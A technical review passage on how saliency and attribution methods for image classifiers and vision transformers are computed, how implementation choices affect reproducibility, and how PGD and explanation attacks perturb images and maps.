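# Reproducibility of saliency and attribution methods under adversarial perturbation

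## Saliency maps, adversarial perturbation and reproducibility

An attribution map, or saliency map, assigns each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a neural network's output. For a photograph that a network labels "goldfish", the map is usually a heatmap whose brightest pixels contributed most to that label. Researchers have proposed many ways of computing these maps and several ways of evaluating them. Published evaluation results often disagree, even when studies name the same method, model and dataset. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the image can also alter the label, the map or both.

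Most of the networks studied are image classifiers. A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a number, called the class score, for each class on a fixed list. A final step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived a map from the class score with one piece of calculus. If the score were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how important its pixel was. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient of the class score $S_c$:

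$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values and kept the largest across the three colour channels, which leaves one number per pixel. Elsewhere in the paper they preferred the raw score to the softmax probability, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The gradient describes the network only very close to $I_0$, so the map may look different for a slightly different image.

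### Feature maps and patches

Many later methods use values from inside the network, so they depend on its architecture. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a grid of results called a feature map. One filter may respond to vertical edges, and another, deeper in the network, to something like fur. Pooling, or filters that skip positions, shrinks the grids. In ResNet-50, a standard CNN, an image of 224 by 224 pixels is reduced to grids of 7 by 7 at the last convolutional layer. The top left cell of each grid still corresponds roughly to the top left of the image. Grad-CAM, a very common attribution method, relies on this correspondence when it combines late feature maps into one heatmap. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), these feature maps tend to carry more information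 about the class than single-pixel gradients do. However, the heatmap is coarse, and software has to enlarge it to fit the image.

A vision transformer (ViT) processes an image as a sequence. In the design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes, the network cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. It adds a trained position vector to each token and puts an extra token, the class token, at the front. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, where each token's new vector draws on a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. A final layer computes the class scores from the class token alone. The common ViT-Base model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each head has its own set of attention weights. A 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches has 196 patches and so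 197 tokens, and the model produces 144 tables of attention weights for it, each 197 by 197. Attention-based attribution methods differ in how they reduce these tables to a 14-by-14 grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that locality is part of every CNN layer, whereas self-attention is global and a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. A token deep in a ViT can carry information from anywhere in the image, so its position is a less reliable guide to image location than position in a CNN.

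### Adversarial perturbation and PGD

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the model's prediction, its attribution map or both. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that a barely perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different data.

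Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain why small perturbations can have large effects. In a weighted sum over $n$ pixel values, where the weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a shift of 0.03 in each changes the sum by more than 4,500 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average because its contributions cancel. A saliency map that is stable under random noise may therefore still change under a perturbation chosen to alter it.

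Researchers commonly measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to all the pixel values, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. An attacker may use any perturbation whose norm is at most a radius $\epsilon$.

The usual setting is an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Image files normally store each of a pixel's three colour values as a whole number from 0 to 255, and attack software rescales these to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255, about 0.031, allows every colour value to change by at most 8 levels in either direction, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If all 150,528 values changed by the full amount, the $\ell_2$ length of the change would be about 12.2. What a radius allows depends on the norm.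 Torchattacks, a widely available code library of attacks, sets the default radius of its $\ell_2$ attack at 1.0, which is a far smaller total change but would allow one colour value to go all the way from 0 to 255 if nothing else changed.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way of searching within the radius. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as a benchmark, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as one. With step size $\alpha$, loss $L$ and correct label $y$, each step is

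$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the allowed region. In the Torchattacks code the procedure runs as follows.

1. Add a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every colour value.
2. Compute the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability, and its gradient with respect to every colour value.
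3. Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the total change to $\pm\epsilon$ and the image to the range from 0 to 1, then return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

The library's defaults are a radius of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and 10 steps. Suppose the random start moves the red value from 120 to 117, and the gradient keeps the same sign. The value rises by two levels per step until it reaches 128 at the sixth step, and clipping keeps it there. Ten steps are enough to cross the whole 16-level range allowed, but they make a fairly modest attack. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong attack may need thousands of steps.

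"PGD at 8/255" also does not fully specify an attack. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), the technical report that accompanied the library, illustrated PGD with the same radius but two steps of 4/255 and no random start. Kim also warned that the attack expects images scaled from 0 to 1, with any further normalisation inside the model.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points on individual images from two small-image datasets. The final losses clustered tightly, but the perturbed images were about as far apart as random points within the radius. Two runs with different random numbers will therefore tend to harm the prediction equally through different pixel changes, and the loss does not control how the attribution map changes.

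PGD in this form is a prediction attack, designed to change the predicted class. An explanation attack is designed to change the saliency map while keeping the prediction the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises such attacks on plain gradients, gradient times input and Grad-CAM, in which a small perturbation changes the map substantially but nearly preserves the output. When a study reports that a method is "robust under attack", readers have to check which of the two attacks it ran.

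### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

A map that an attack leaves unchanged may still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They argue that faithfulness should not be tested by human judgement, since people who could tell whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also object to using human-made labels, which record what the model should have done rather than what it did. This objection applies to scoring maps against hand-drawn object outlines. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly.

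A third property is stability, or how little the map changes when the input changes slightly. Stability is linked to faithfulness by what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, which states that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives very different maps for two near-identical images with the same output cannot be faithful. But a stable method is not necessarily faithful, since one that returned the same grey square for every image would be perfectly stable and worthless. The inference also requires the outputs to match. If PGD has changed the prediction from "goldfish" to "tennis ball", the computation inside the network has changed, and a faithful map should probably change with it.

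Faithfulness and stability are easy to confuse. A 2024 study by Lijie Hu and colleagues proposed a way of making vision transformers "faithful", by which it meant that when the input moves within a fixed radius, the prediction and the most relevant entries of the attention vector both stay largely the same. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce that study and objected that this definition describes stability. They said they would rather call such a model a robust ViT. The objection seems right, because neither condition compares the map with anything the network computes.

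*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers cannot measure it directly and must use proxies that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that any explanation simplifies, so someone will always find a counterexample. They called for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

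### Repeating, rerunning and rebuilding

*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) follows the computing society ACM in distinguishing three ways of getting the same number again. Repeatability means the original team can repeat its own run on its own machine. Reproducibility means another team can do so elsewhere with the original code and data. Replicability means another team can rebuild the experiment from the paper with its own code.

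Plain verbs such as "rebuilt" are safer than "reproduced" and "replicated", because the definitions of those two terms vary. ACM swapped its definitions of them in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so the same word can refer to opposite things on an older and a newer paper. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) also counts a rebuilt experiment as a kind of reproducibility, which it calls "independent".

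Each level adds more sources of difference. Even repeated runs on one machine can vary if nobody fixes the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices. In PGD, those choices include the starting point. Running the code elsewhere adds differences in hardware and software versions, and Raff and colleagues note that rounding can make the same mathematical operation give slightly different results across implementations and machines. Rebuilding adds every choice that the paper left out. Kurek and colleagues had a demonstration notebook but lacked most of the experiment scripts, so their work falls somewhere between rerunning and rebuilding.

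Whether a result counts as reproduced also depends on what has to match. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, distinguish an experiment's outcome from its analysis and its interpretation. Two teams may obtain different scores for six attribution methods and still agree on which is best. They also describe a trade-off: running the same code on the same data makes agreement more likely but repeats any errors in the original, while rebuilding the experiment makes agreement harder to achieve but more informative.

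### Map, score and second team

Three questions about attribution under attack are easily confused. The first is whether the attack changes the map. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) tests this by using two measures of image similarity to compare maps before and after an attack that preserves the model's outputs. The second is whether the attack changes the map's score, such as its overlap with an object outline. A map may shift from a fish's head to its tail and keep the same overlap, while a slight fade across the whole map may push its values below a threshold and change the score. The third is whether a second team gets the same score from the same experiment. Scores can differ between teams even without an attack, so a drop from one paper's unattacked score to another paper's attacked score mixes the effect of the attack with the difference between the teams.

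The answers matter in practice to doctors and developers of medical software. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* lists Grad-CAM among the most widely used explanation techniques in medical imaging. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. They saw the same scans twice in a fixed order, so familiarity may account for part of the gain. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that a map can help its users without being faithful also applies here. By contrast, surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated saliency maps the least effective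 of the explanation types they saw.

The review *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that harmless noise in a heart recording can drastically change a heatmap without changing the prediction, and that an appealing heatmap may lead clinicians to accept a wrong classification. It adds that regulators increasingly demand formal verification that explanations are reproducible.

A score is often the only evidence a buyer or regulator has that the maps are any good. The lung cancer study reported a mean overlap of 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1, between its heatmaps and the lesions that radiologists had outlined. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that the overlap between saliency maps and experts' annotations varied substantially when each of three chest X-ray models was trained five times with only the random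 initial weights changed. A hospital comparing two products on their overlap scores needs to know whether the difference between them is larger than this variation.

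## How attribution methods compute a map

The published formula of an attribution method specifies most of the computation, but a programmer still has to choose a layer, decide how to handle negative values and scale the result for display. Two implementations of the same formula may differ in these choices.

Some attribution methods differentiate the class score, some distribute it backward through the network, and others combine a transformer's attention weights. Methods that use the class score can produce a map for any of the network's classes, including one it did not predict, while methods that use only attention weights produce the same map for every class.

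| Method | Uses gradients of the class score | Can explain a chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | Weakly |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Weakly |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | Weakly |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Yes |
| Raw attention | No | No |
| Rollout | No | No |
| LRP | No, it has its own backward rules | Weakly |
| Transformer Attribution | Yes, together with LRP | Yes |
| AttnLRP | No, it has its own backward rules | Yes |

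"Weakly" means that the map hardly depends on the class, even though the formula includes it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports this for pixel-level gradient maps, which looked nearly identical for the cat and the dog in one photograph. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) reports it for gradient methods and for LRP.

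### Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, $|\partial S_c(x)/\partial x|$ for a class score $S_c$ and an image $x$, measures how sensitive the score is to each input value, which can differ a lot from how much that value contributes to the score. In a score of $2a + b$, with $a = 0.01$ and $b = 1$, $a$ has the larger gradient but contributes only 0.02 of the total 1.02. The gradient times input method multiplies each gradient by its input, which gives the contributions, 0.02 and 1.

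Even the plain gradient method requires some choices. The programmer can differentiate either the raw score or the softmax probability, and has to combine the gradients for the three colour channels into one value per pixel. If the gradients for red, green and blue are 0.5, −0.4 and 0, taking the largest absolute value gives 0.5, while adding them gives 0.1.

A gradient can also be zero at a pixel that mattered. Suppose a class score rises from 0 to 1 as one pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although the pixel produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over a series of images between a baseline $x'$, often plain black, and the real image $x$. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give the formula as

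$$M_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. In the example the gradient is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 1 and the pixel receives a score of 1. With exact integration, the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the class score of the image and that of the baseline.

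The main choice in Integrated Gradients is the baseline. Any pixel that equals its baseline value scores zero, so with a black baseline, the black pixels in a cat's fur score zero however much the network relied on them. Code approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and each step requires a backward pass. Nishankar and colleagues measured 480 milliseconds per image for Integrated Gradients, against 32 for the plain gradient. Using fewer steps saves time but makes the approximation less accurate.

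SmoothGrad addresses a different weakness. In deep networks the gradient can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, an effect that Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, discuss under the name of gradient shattering. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $N$ times and averages the gradients:

$$M_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S_c(x + \eta_n)}{\partial x}, \qquad \eta_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

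SmoothGrad averages the gradients from $N$ noisy copies of an image, while VarGrad takes their variance. The programmer sets $N$, the noise level $\sigma$ and the random seed, and chooses whether to add the noise before or after preprocessing. Standard ImageNet preprocessing divides colour values by about 0.225, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ on an image scaled from 0 to 1 becomes noise with $\sigma \approx 0.44$ after that step. The map also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If two noisy copies give a pixel gradients of +1 and −1, the mean is 0, but the mean of the absolute values is 1.

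### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM differentiates the class score with respect to feature maps instead of pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its filters tend to respond to object parts and its grid still preserves their positions. The method gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the gradient of the class score averaged over the map's $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

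It then adds up the weighted maps and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. One is active only at the top left and has a weight of 0.5. The other is active only at the bottom right and has a weight of −0.2, so activity there lowers the class score.

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

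ReLU leaves only the top left cell lit. Taking absolute values lights both cells, with the bottom right at 40% of the brightness of the top left, but the heatmap doesn't show that the bottom right cell counted against the class. If the code instead skips ReLU and rescales the signed values to run from 0 to 1, the bottom right goes to 0 and the two inactive cells rise to about 0.29.

Selvaraju and colleagues justified ReLU by arguing that negative locations probably belong to other classes. They also reported that without it the map sometimes covered more than the object and located it less well. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, argue for keeping the sign. Their related method, BiCAM, colours supporting patches red and opposing patches blue. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the colours swap when the user asks about the other animal. The blue region helps a reader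 who wants to know why the network rejected "zebra", but it tends to get in the way when the goal is to locate a single object.

Many other details of a Grad-CAM map depend on the code. Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer and the raw score before softmax, and reported that maps from earlier layers distinguished classes less well. To combine the grid with a finer pixel map, they enlarged it with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells. A programmer may choose a different layer, interpolation or way of scaling brightness. Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every method's map before scaling it from 0 to 1. Taking the absolute value doesn't change a Grad-CAM map if ReLU has already been applied, but without ReLU it produces the two-cell map above.

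### Carrying Grad-CAM over to a vision transformer

Grad-CAM needs grids, but a ViT works on a list of tokens. For ViT-Base and a 224-by-224-pixel image, the usual conversion from tokens to grids has four steps.

1. Choose a layer and record its 197 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers, along with the gradient of the class score for every number.
2. Drop the class token, which has no position in the image.
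3. Arrange the other 196 tokens in a grid of 14 by 14, so that each of the 768 numbers becomes a feature map.
4. Apply the Grad-CAM formula and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In a ViT that classifies from the class token, a map computed from the output of the last transformer block, the counterpart of a CNN's last convolutional layer, is blank. After that block the tokens exchange no more information, and the class scores depend only on the class token. Changing a patch token there changes no score, so every gradient on the grid is zero and so are all 768 weights. Chefer and colleagues pointed out this problem.

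At least two methods appear in the literature as Grad-CAM on a ViT, and they start from different quantities. Nishankar and colleagues used the normalisation layer at the input of the last block, which is the standard recipe in the pytorch-grad-cam library. At that point the patch tokens can still pass information to the class token through the block's self-attention, so gradients reach them. Chefer and colleagues instead used the class token's attention in the last layer as the feature map. With 12 heads, this gives 12 grids of attention weights to combine, rather than 768 grids of token values.

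The procedure differs for other transformers. Swin has no class token, and its final 7 by 7 spatial grid does receive gradients, so Nishankar and colleagues used that grid directly. Some DeiT models have a distillation token in addition to the class token, and the programmer has to drop both. A sentence such as "we applied Grad-CAM to the last layer" is therefore too vague to identify the computation, which depends on the block, the point inside the block, and whether the code used token values or attention weights.

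### The ratio in Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM gives every location in a feature map the same share, $1/Z$, in that map's weight. Grad-CAM++ gives each location its own coefficient and counts only positive gradients:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right), \qquad
\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 S_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2 S_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \displaystyle\sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k \dfrac{\partial^3 S_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}$$

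The weakness is in the denominator, which adds twice the second derivative to a sum of third-order terms and can pass through zero. Suppose the second derivative is 1. If the third-order sum is −0.1, the denominator is 1.9 and the coefficient is about 0.53. If the sum is −1.9, the denominator is 0.1 and the coefficient is 10. At −2.1 the coefficient is −10, so a small change in the image can reverse the sign of a large weight.

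Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention makes the denominator more likely to vanish. The method's derivatives are well behaved if the class score is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps, as its derivation assumes. In a standard ViT, however, every patch token affects the class token through one shared softmax, so the third-order sum has many terms of varying sign, which can cancel the second-order term. In Swin, which computes attention within small windows, each location depends on few neighbours, so the sum has few terms and the second-order term usually dominates. Plain Grad-CAM's gradients pass through the same softmax, but the method only averages first-order gradients, so it has no denominator that could vanish.

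Nishankar and colleagues inferred this explanation from stability scores in which Grad-CAM++ was far less stable than Grad-CAM on a standard ViT and about equally stable on Swin. They also reran both methods with shared code that differed only in the weight formula, which makes an ordinary bug less likely. But they did not measure the denominator, so the mechanism remains a plausible hypothesis. Implementations must also handle values near zero, for example by adding a small constant, and may compute the higher derivatives exactly or approximate them from the first derivative.

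### Raw attention and Rollout

A transformer offers another source of maps in its attention weights. In each head, every token produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value. With $d_h$ as the length of a key, the head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Row $i$ of $A$ holds the shares in which token $i$ mixes the values of all tokens, and each row adds up to one. Raw attention takes the class token's row in the last layer and averages it over the $H$ heads:

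$$M_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(L)}_{h,\,\text{cls}}$$

The class token's row of attention weights, without the entry for the token itself, forms a 14 by 14 grid. The calculation needs no backward pass, but it omits the value vectors, so the map can give a large weight to a patch that contributes almost nothing because its value vector is tiny. The programmer can also pick a different layer, keep heads separate, or take the largest weight across heads instead of the mean.

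Since earlier layers have already mixed the tokens, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed Rollout to trace the mixing back to the input. Every attention layer adds its result to the token it started from, through what is known as a residual or skip connection. If $V_l$ stands for the tokens entering a layer and $W_l$ for its attention weights averaged over heads, the output is $V_l + W_l V_l$, or $(W_l + I)V_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Abnar and Zuidema halve this sum so that rows still add up to one, and multiply the layers together with later layers on the left:

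$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Two tokens and two layers are enough to see how it works. Let the attention weights be

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity and multiplying gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.625&0.375\\0.275&0.725\end{pmatrix}$$

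If the network classifies from the first token, Rollout attributes 62.5% of that token to the first input token and 37.5% to the second. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains such an entry as a sum over paths. Here the 62.5% is the sum of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 from the path that stays at the first token through both layers and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 from the path that passes through the second token.

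The example also makes it easy to test changes to the code. Multiplying in the opposite order gives a first row of (0.65, 0.35). Leaving out the identity gives (0.4, 0.6), which reverses the ranking of the tokens. Chefer and colleagues write Rollout with $I + W$ and no factor of one half, which gives (2.5, 1.5). This is the same map up to scaling, because each layer's matrix is doubled.

Abnar and Zuidema compared raw attention and Rollout against a test that blanks out one input token at a time, using a six-layer language model. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with the test's results was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for Rollout, but they cautioned that Rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. Chefer and colleagues criticise it for treating layers as if they combined linearly and for failing to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Averaging heads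 is another simplification, and Achtibat and colleagues mention a version that filters out extreme values to reduce noise. The usual form of Rollout also needs a class token that attends to the whole image, so Nishankar and colleagues left it undefined for Swin.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score for the chosen class and passes it backwards as relevance, one layer at a time, until every pixel or patch has a share. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its conservation principle: the contributions in each layer add up to the score for the prediction.

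For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $W_{ji}$ and outputs $z_j$, Achtibat and colleagues give the basic rule as

$$R_i = \sum_j W_{ji}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{z_j + \varepsilon}$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to each output. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, if a layer has one output, $z = 3x_1 - x_2$, and inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the first input contributes 6 and the second contributes −1, for an output of 5. If the output has a relevance of 5, the inputs receive 6 and −1.

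Another common rule counts only positive contributions, and in the same layer it gives 5 and 0. The gamma rule lies between the two and strengthens positive weights by an adjustable factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight of 3 becomes 6, and the inputs receive about 5.45 and −0.45. All these results add up to 5, so conservation limits the possible maps but does not determine a unique one.

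Relevance propagation rules do not handle some transformer operations well. In a skip connection, two large values of opposite sign may nearly cancel. If 1,000 and −999 are added to give 1, their shares of relevance are 1,000 and −999, which still add up to 1 but swamp everything else on the map. Chefer and colleagues introduced a normalisation to prevent this. Multiplication can fail to preserve the total. For 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 to both, so the total relevance is 12 instead of 6.

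Achtibat and colleagues report that a local linear approximation of LayerNorm, the step that rescales each token, assigns almost all the relevance to a constant term, so hardly any reaches the tokens. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the parts that need special rules, and it treated LayerNorm's divisor as a fixed number. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions of LRP for transformers overlooked the position vectors and so violated conservation.

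"LRP" on a transformer can therefore refer to many different computations. Implementations can differ in which rule they apply to each layer, how large $\varepsilon$ is, whether relevance assigned to a bias term is discarded or redistributed to the inputs, and where the backward pass stops. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped at the attention heads because it aimed to rank them, and Chefer and colleagues tested a version of this as "partial LRP" alongside the full method. Kurek and colleagues found that two code bases passed relevance through linear layers differently, and that LRP's scores changed with the code.

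### Transformer Attribution and Attribution Rollout

At the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021, Chefer and colleagues presented a method that combines three of these ideas, which later papers call Transformer Attribution (TA). Like Rollout, TA multiplies across layers, but it replaces the attention weights with numbers that depend on the chosen class.

For every block $b$ the method needs two quantities of the same shape as the attention weights. One is $\nabla A^{(b)}$, the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight. The other is $R^{(b)}$, the relevance that LRP assigns to each attention weight. The method multiplies them entry by entry, discards negative values, averages over heads and adds the identity for the skip connection:

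$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+}$$

$$C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \cdot \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

$\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads, and the plus sign keeps only positive values. Chefer and colleagues number the blocks from the output, so $\bar{A}^{(1)}$ belongs to the last block and the matrices are multiplied in the same order as in Rollout. The map is the class token's row of $C$, without the class token's own entry, reshaped into a grid and enlarged with bilinear interpolation.

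Both the gradient and the relevance start from the chosen class, which is the method's biggest difference from Rollout. Chefer and colleagues found that, for images with two objects, only Grad-CAM and their own method gave visibly different maps for the two classes, and they considered the Grad-CAM maps unconvincing.

Achtibat and colleagues object that the product approximates a squared relevance, so its entries no longer divide the class score into parts. They also note that Chefer, Gur and Wolf later published a version without LRP, which multiplies the gradient by the attention weights themselves. They report that this version gave more faithful results in layers that link two sequences. In a paper, "the method of Chefer et al." may refer to either version, and neither can represent evidence against a class.

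The formula for TA is fairly complete, but it can still be implemented in different ways because the plus sign, which discards negative values, could apply before or after averaging over heads. If two heads have products of 0.3 and −0.3, discarding negatives first gives a mean of 0.15, while averaging first gives 0. The accompanying text refers to the positive values of the product, which suggests that negatives are discarded first.

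Scale also matters, unlike in Rollout. Doubling every product doubles the contribution of paths that pass through attention once and quadruples that of paths that pass through it twice, but leaves the identity unchanged, so the map changes shape. Chefer and colleagues set the starting relevance of the chosen class to 1, and a programmer who started from the class score would get a different map. Differentiating the softmax probability instead of the raw score would also change the map. The paper describes the network's output as a probability vector, so a reader could reasonably differentiate either.

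Li Xu and colleagues published Attribution Rollout, a newer method related to Rollout, in 2022. It carries attribution scores through the layers, while Rollout carries plain attention weights. Kurek and colleagues count it among the methods that use gradients, and they tested Xu's implementation with its default settings.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP returns to pure relevance propagation and supplies rules for the operations that earlier versions handled badly. Achtibat and colleagues use the basic rule for linear layers and pass relevance unchanged through LayerNorm and through functions that act on one number at a time. For a product, each factor receives half. In the example of 2 × 3 = 6, both factors get 3 and the total stays at 6. Applied to the attention output $O = AV$, this gives each attention weight a relevance of

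$$R_{ji} = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

The softmax rule is more contentious. For inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, it reads

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\left(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\right)$$

For inputs of 1 and 0, softmax returns about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 1, the first input receives about 0.27, the second receives nothing, and the remaining 0.73 goes to a hidden constant term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by arguing that softmax returns equal positive shares even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output does not come from the inputs. *XAI for Transformers* requires strict conservation, so it treats the attention weights as constants and sends no relevance through the softmax. The definition of LRP requires neither approach, but the choice determines whether queries and keys receive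 any relevance.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) objects to the rule for products because its result depends on the order of multiplication. The factor $a$ receives a quarter of the relevance if a network computes $(ab)c$, but half if it computes $a(bc)$. The two networks give the same output for every input, but their maps differ. This is a serious objection if a map is supposed to describe what a network computes rather than how its code is written. Supporters of the rule could reply that the steps of a computation are part of the model's reasoning, but that is harder to defend when a software library may reorder the steps for speed.

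For vision transformers, the programmer must also set $\gamma$. Achtibat and colleagues found relevance maps much noisier in ViTs than in language models, so they applied the gamma rule only in ViTs, on the linear layers. They list the need to tune $\gamma$ as a limitation. The released AttnLRP code has no rules for the windowed attention in Swin. It can still return a map for Swin by falling back on generic rules, but Nishankar and colleagues declined to report such maps as AttnLRP.

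## What adversarial perturbation does to a map

An attacker who may change every colour value by a few levels still has to decide what to aim at. A prediction attack looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss $L$ for the correct label $y$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The map appears nowhere in this problem. An explanation attack makes the map the objective and turns the predicted class $\hat y$ into a constraint. In the form that Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, gave it, the attacker solves

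$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\quad \hat{y}(x+\delta)=\hat{y}(x)$$

where $I$ is the attribution map and $D$ measures how far apart two maps are.

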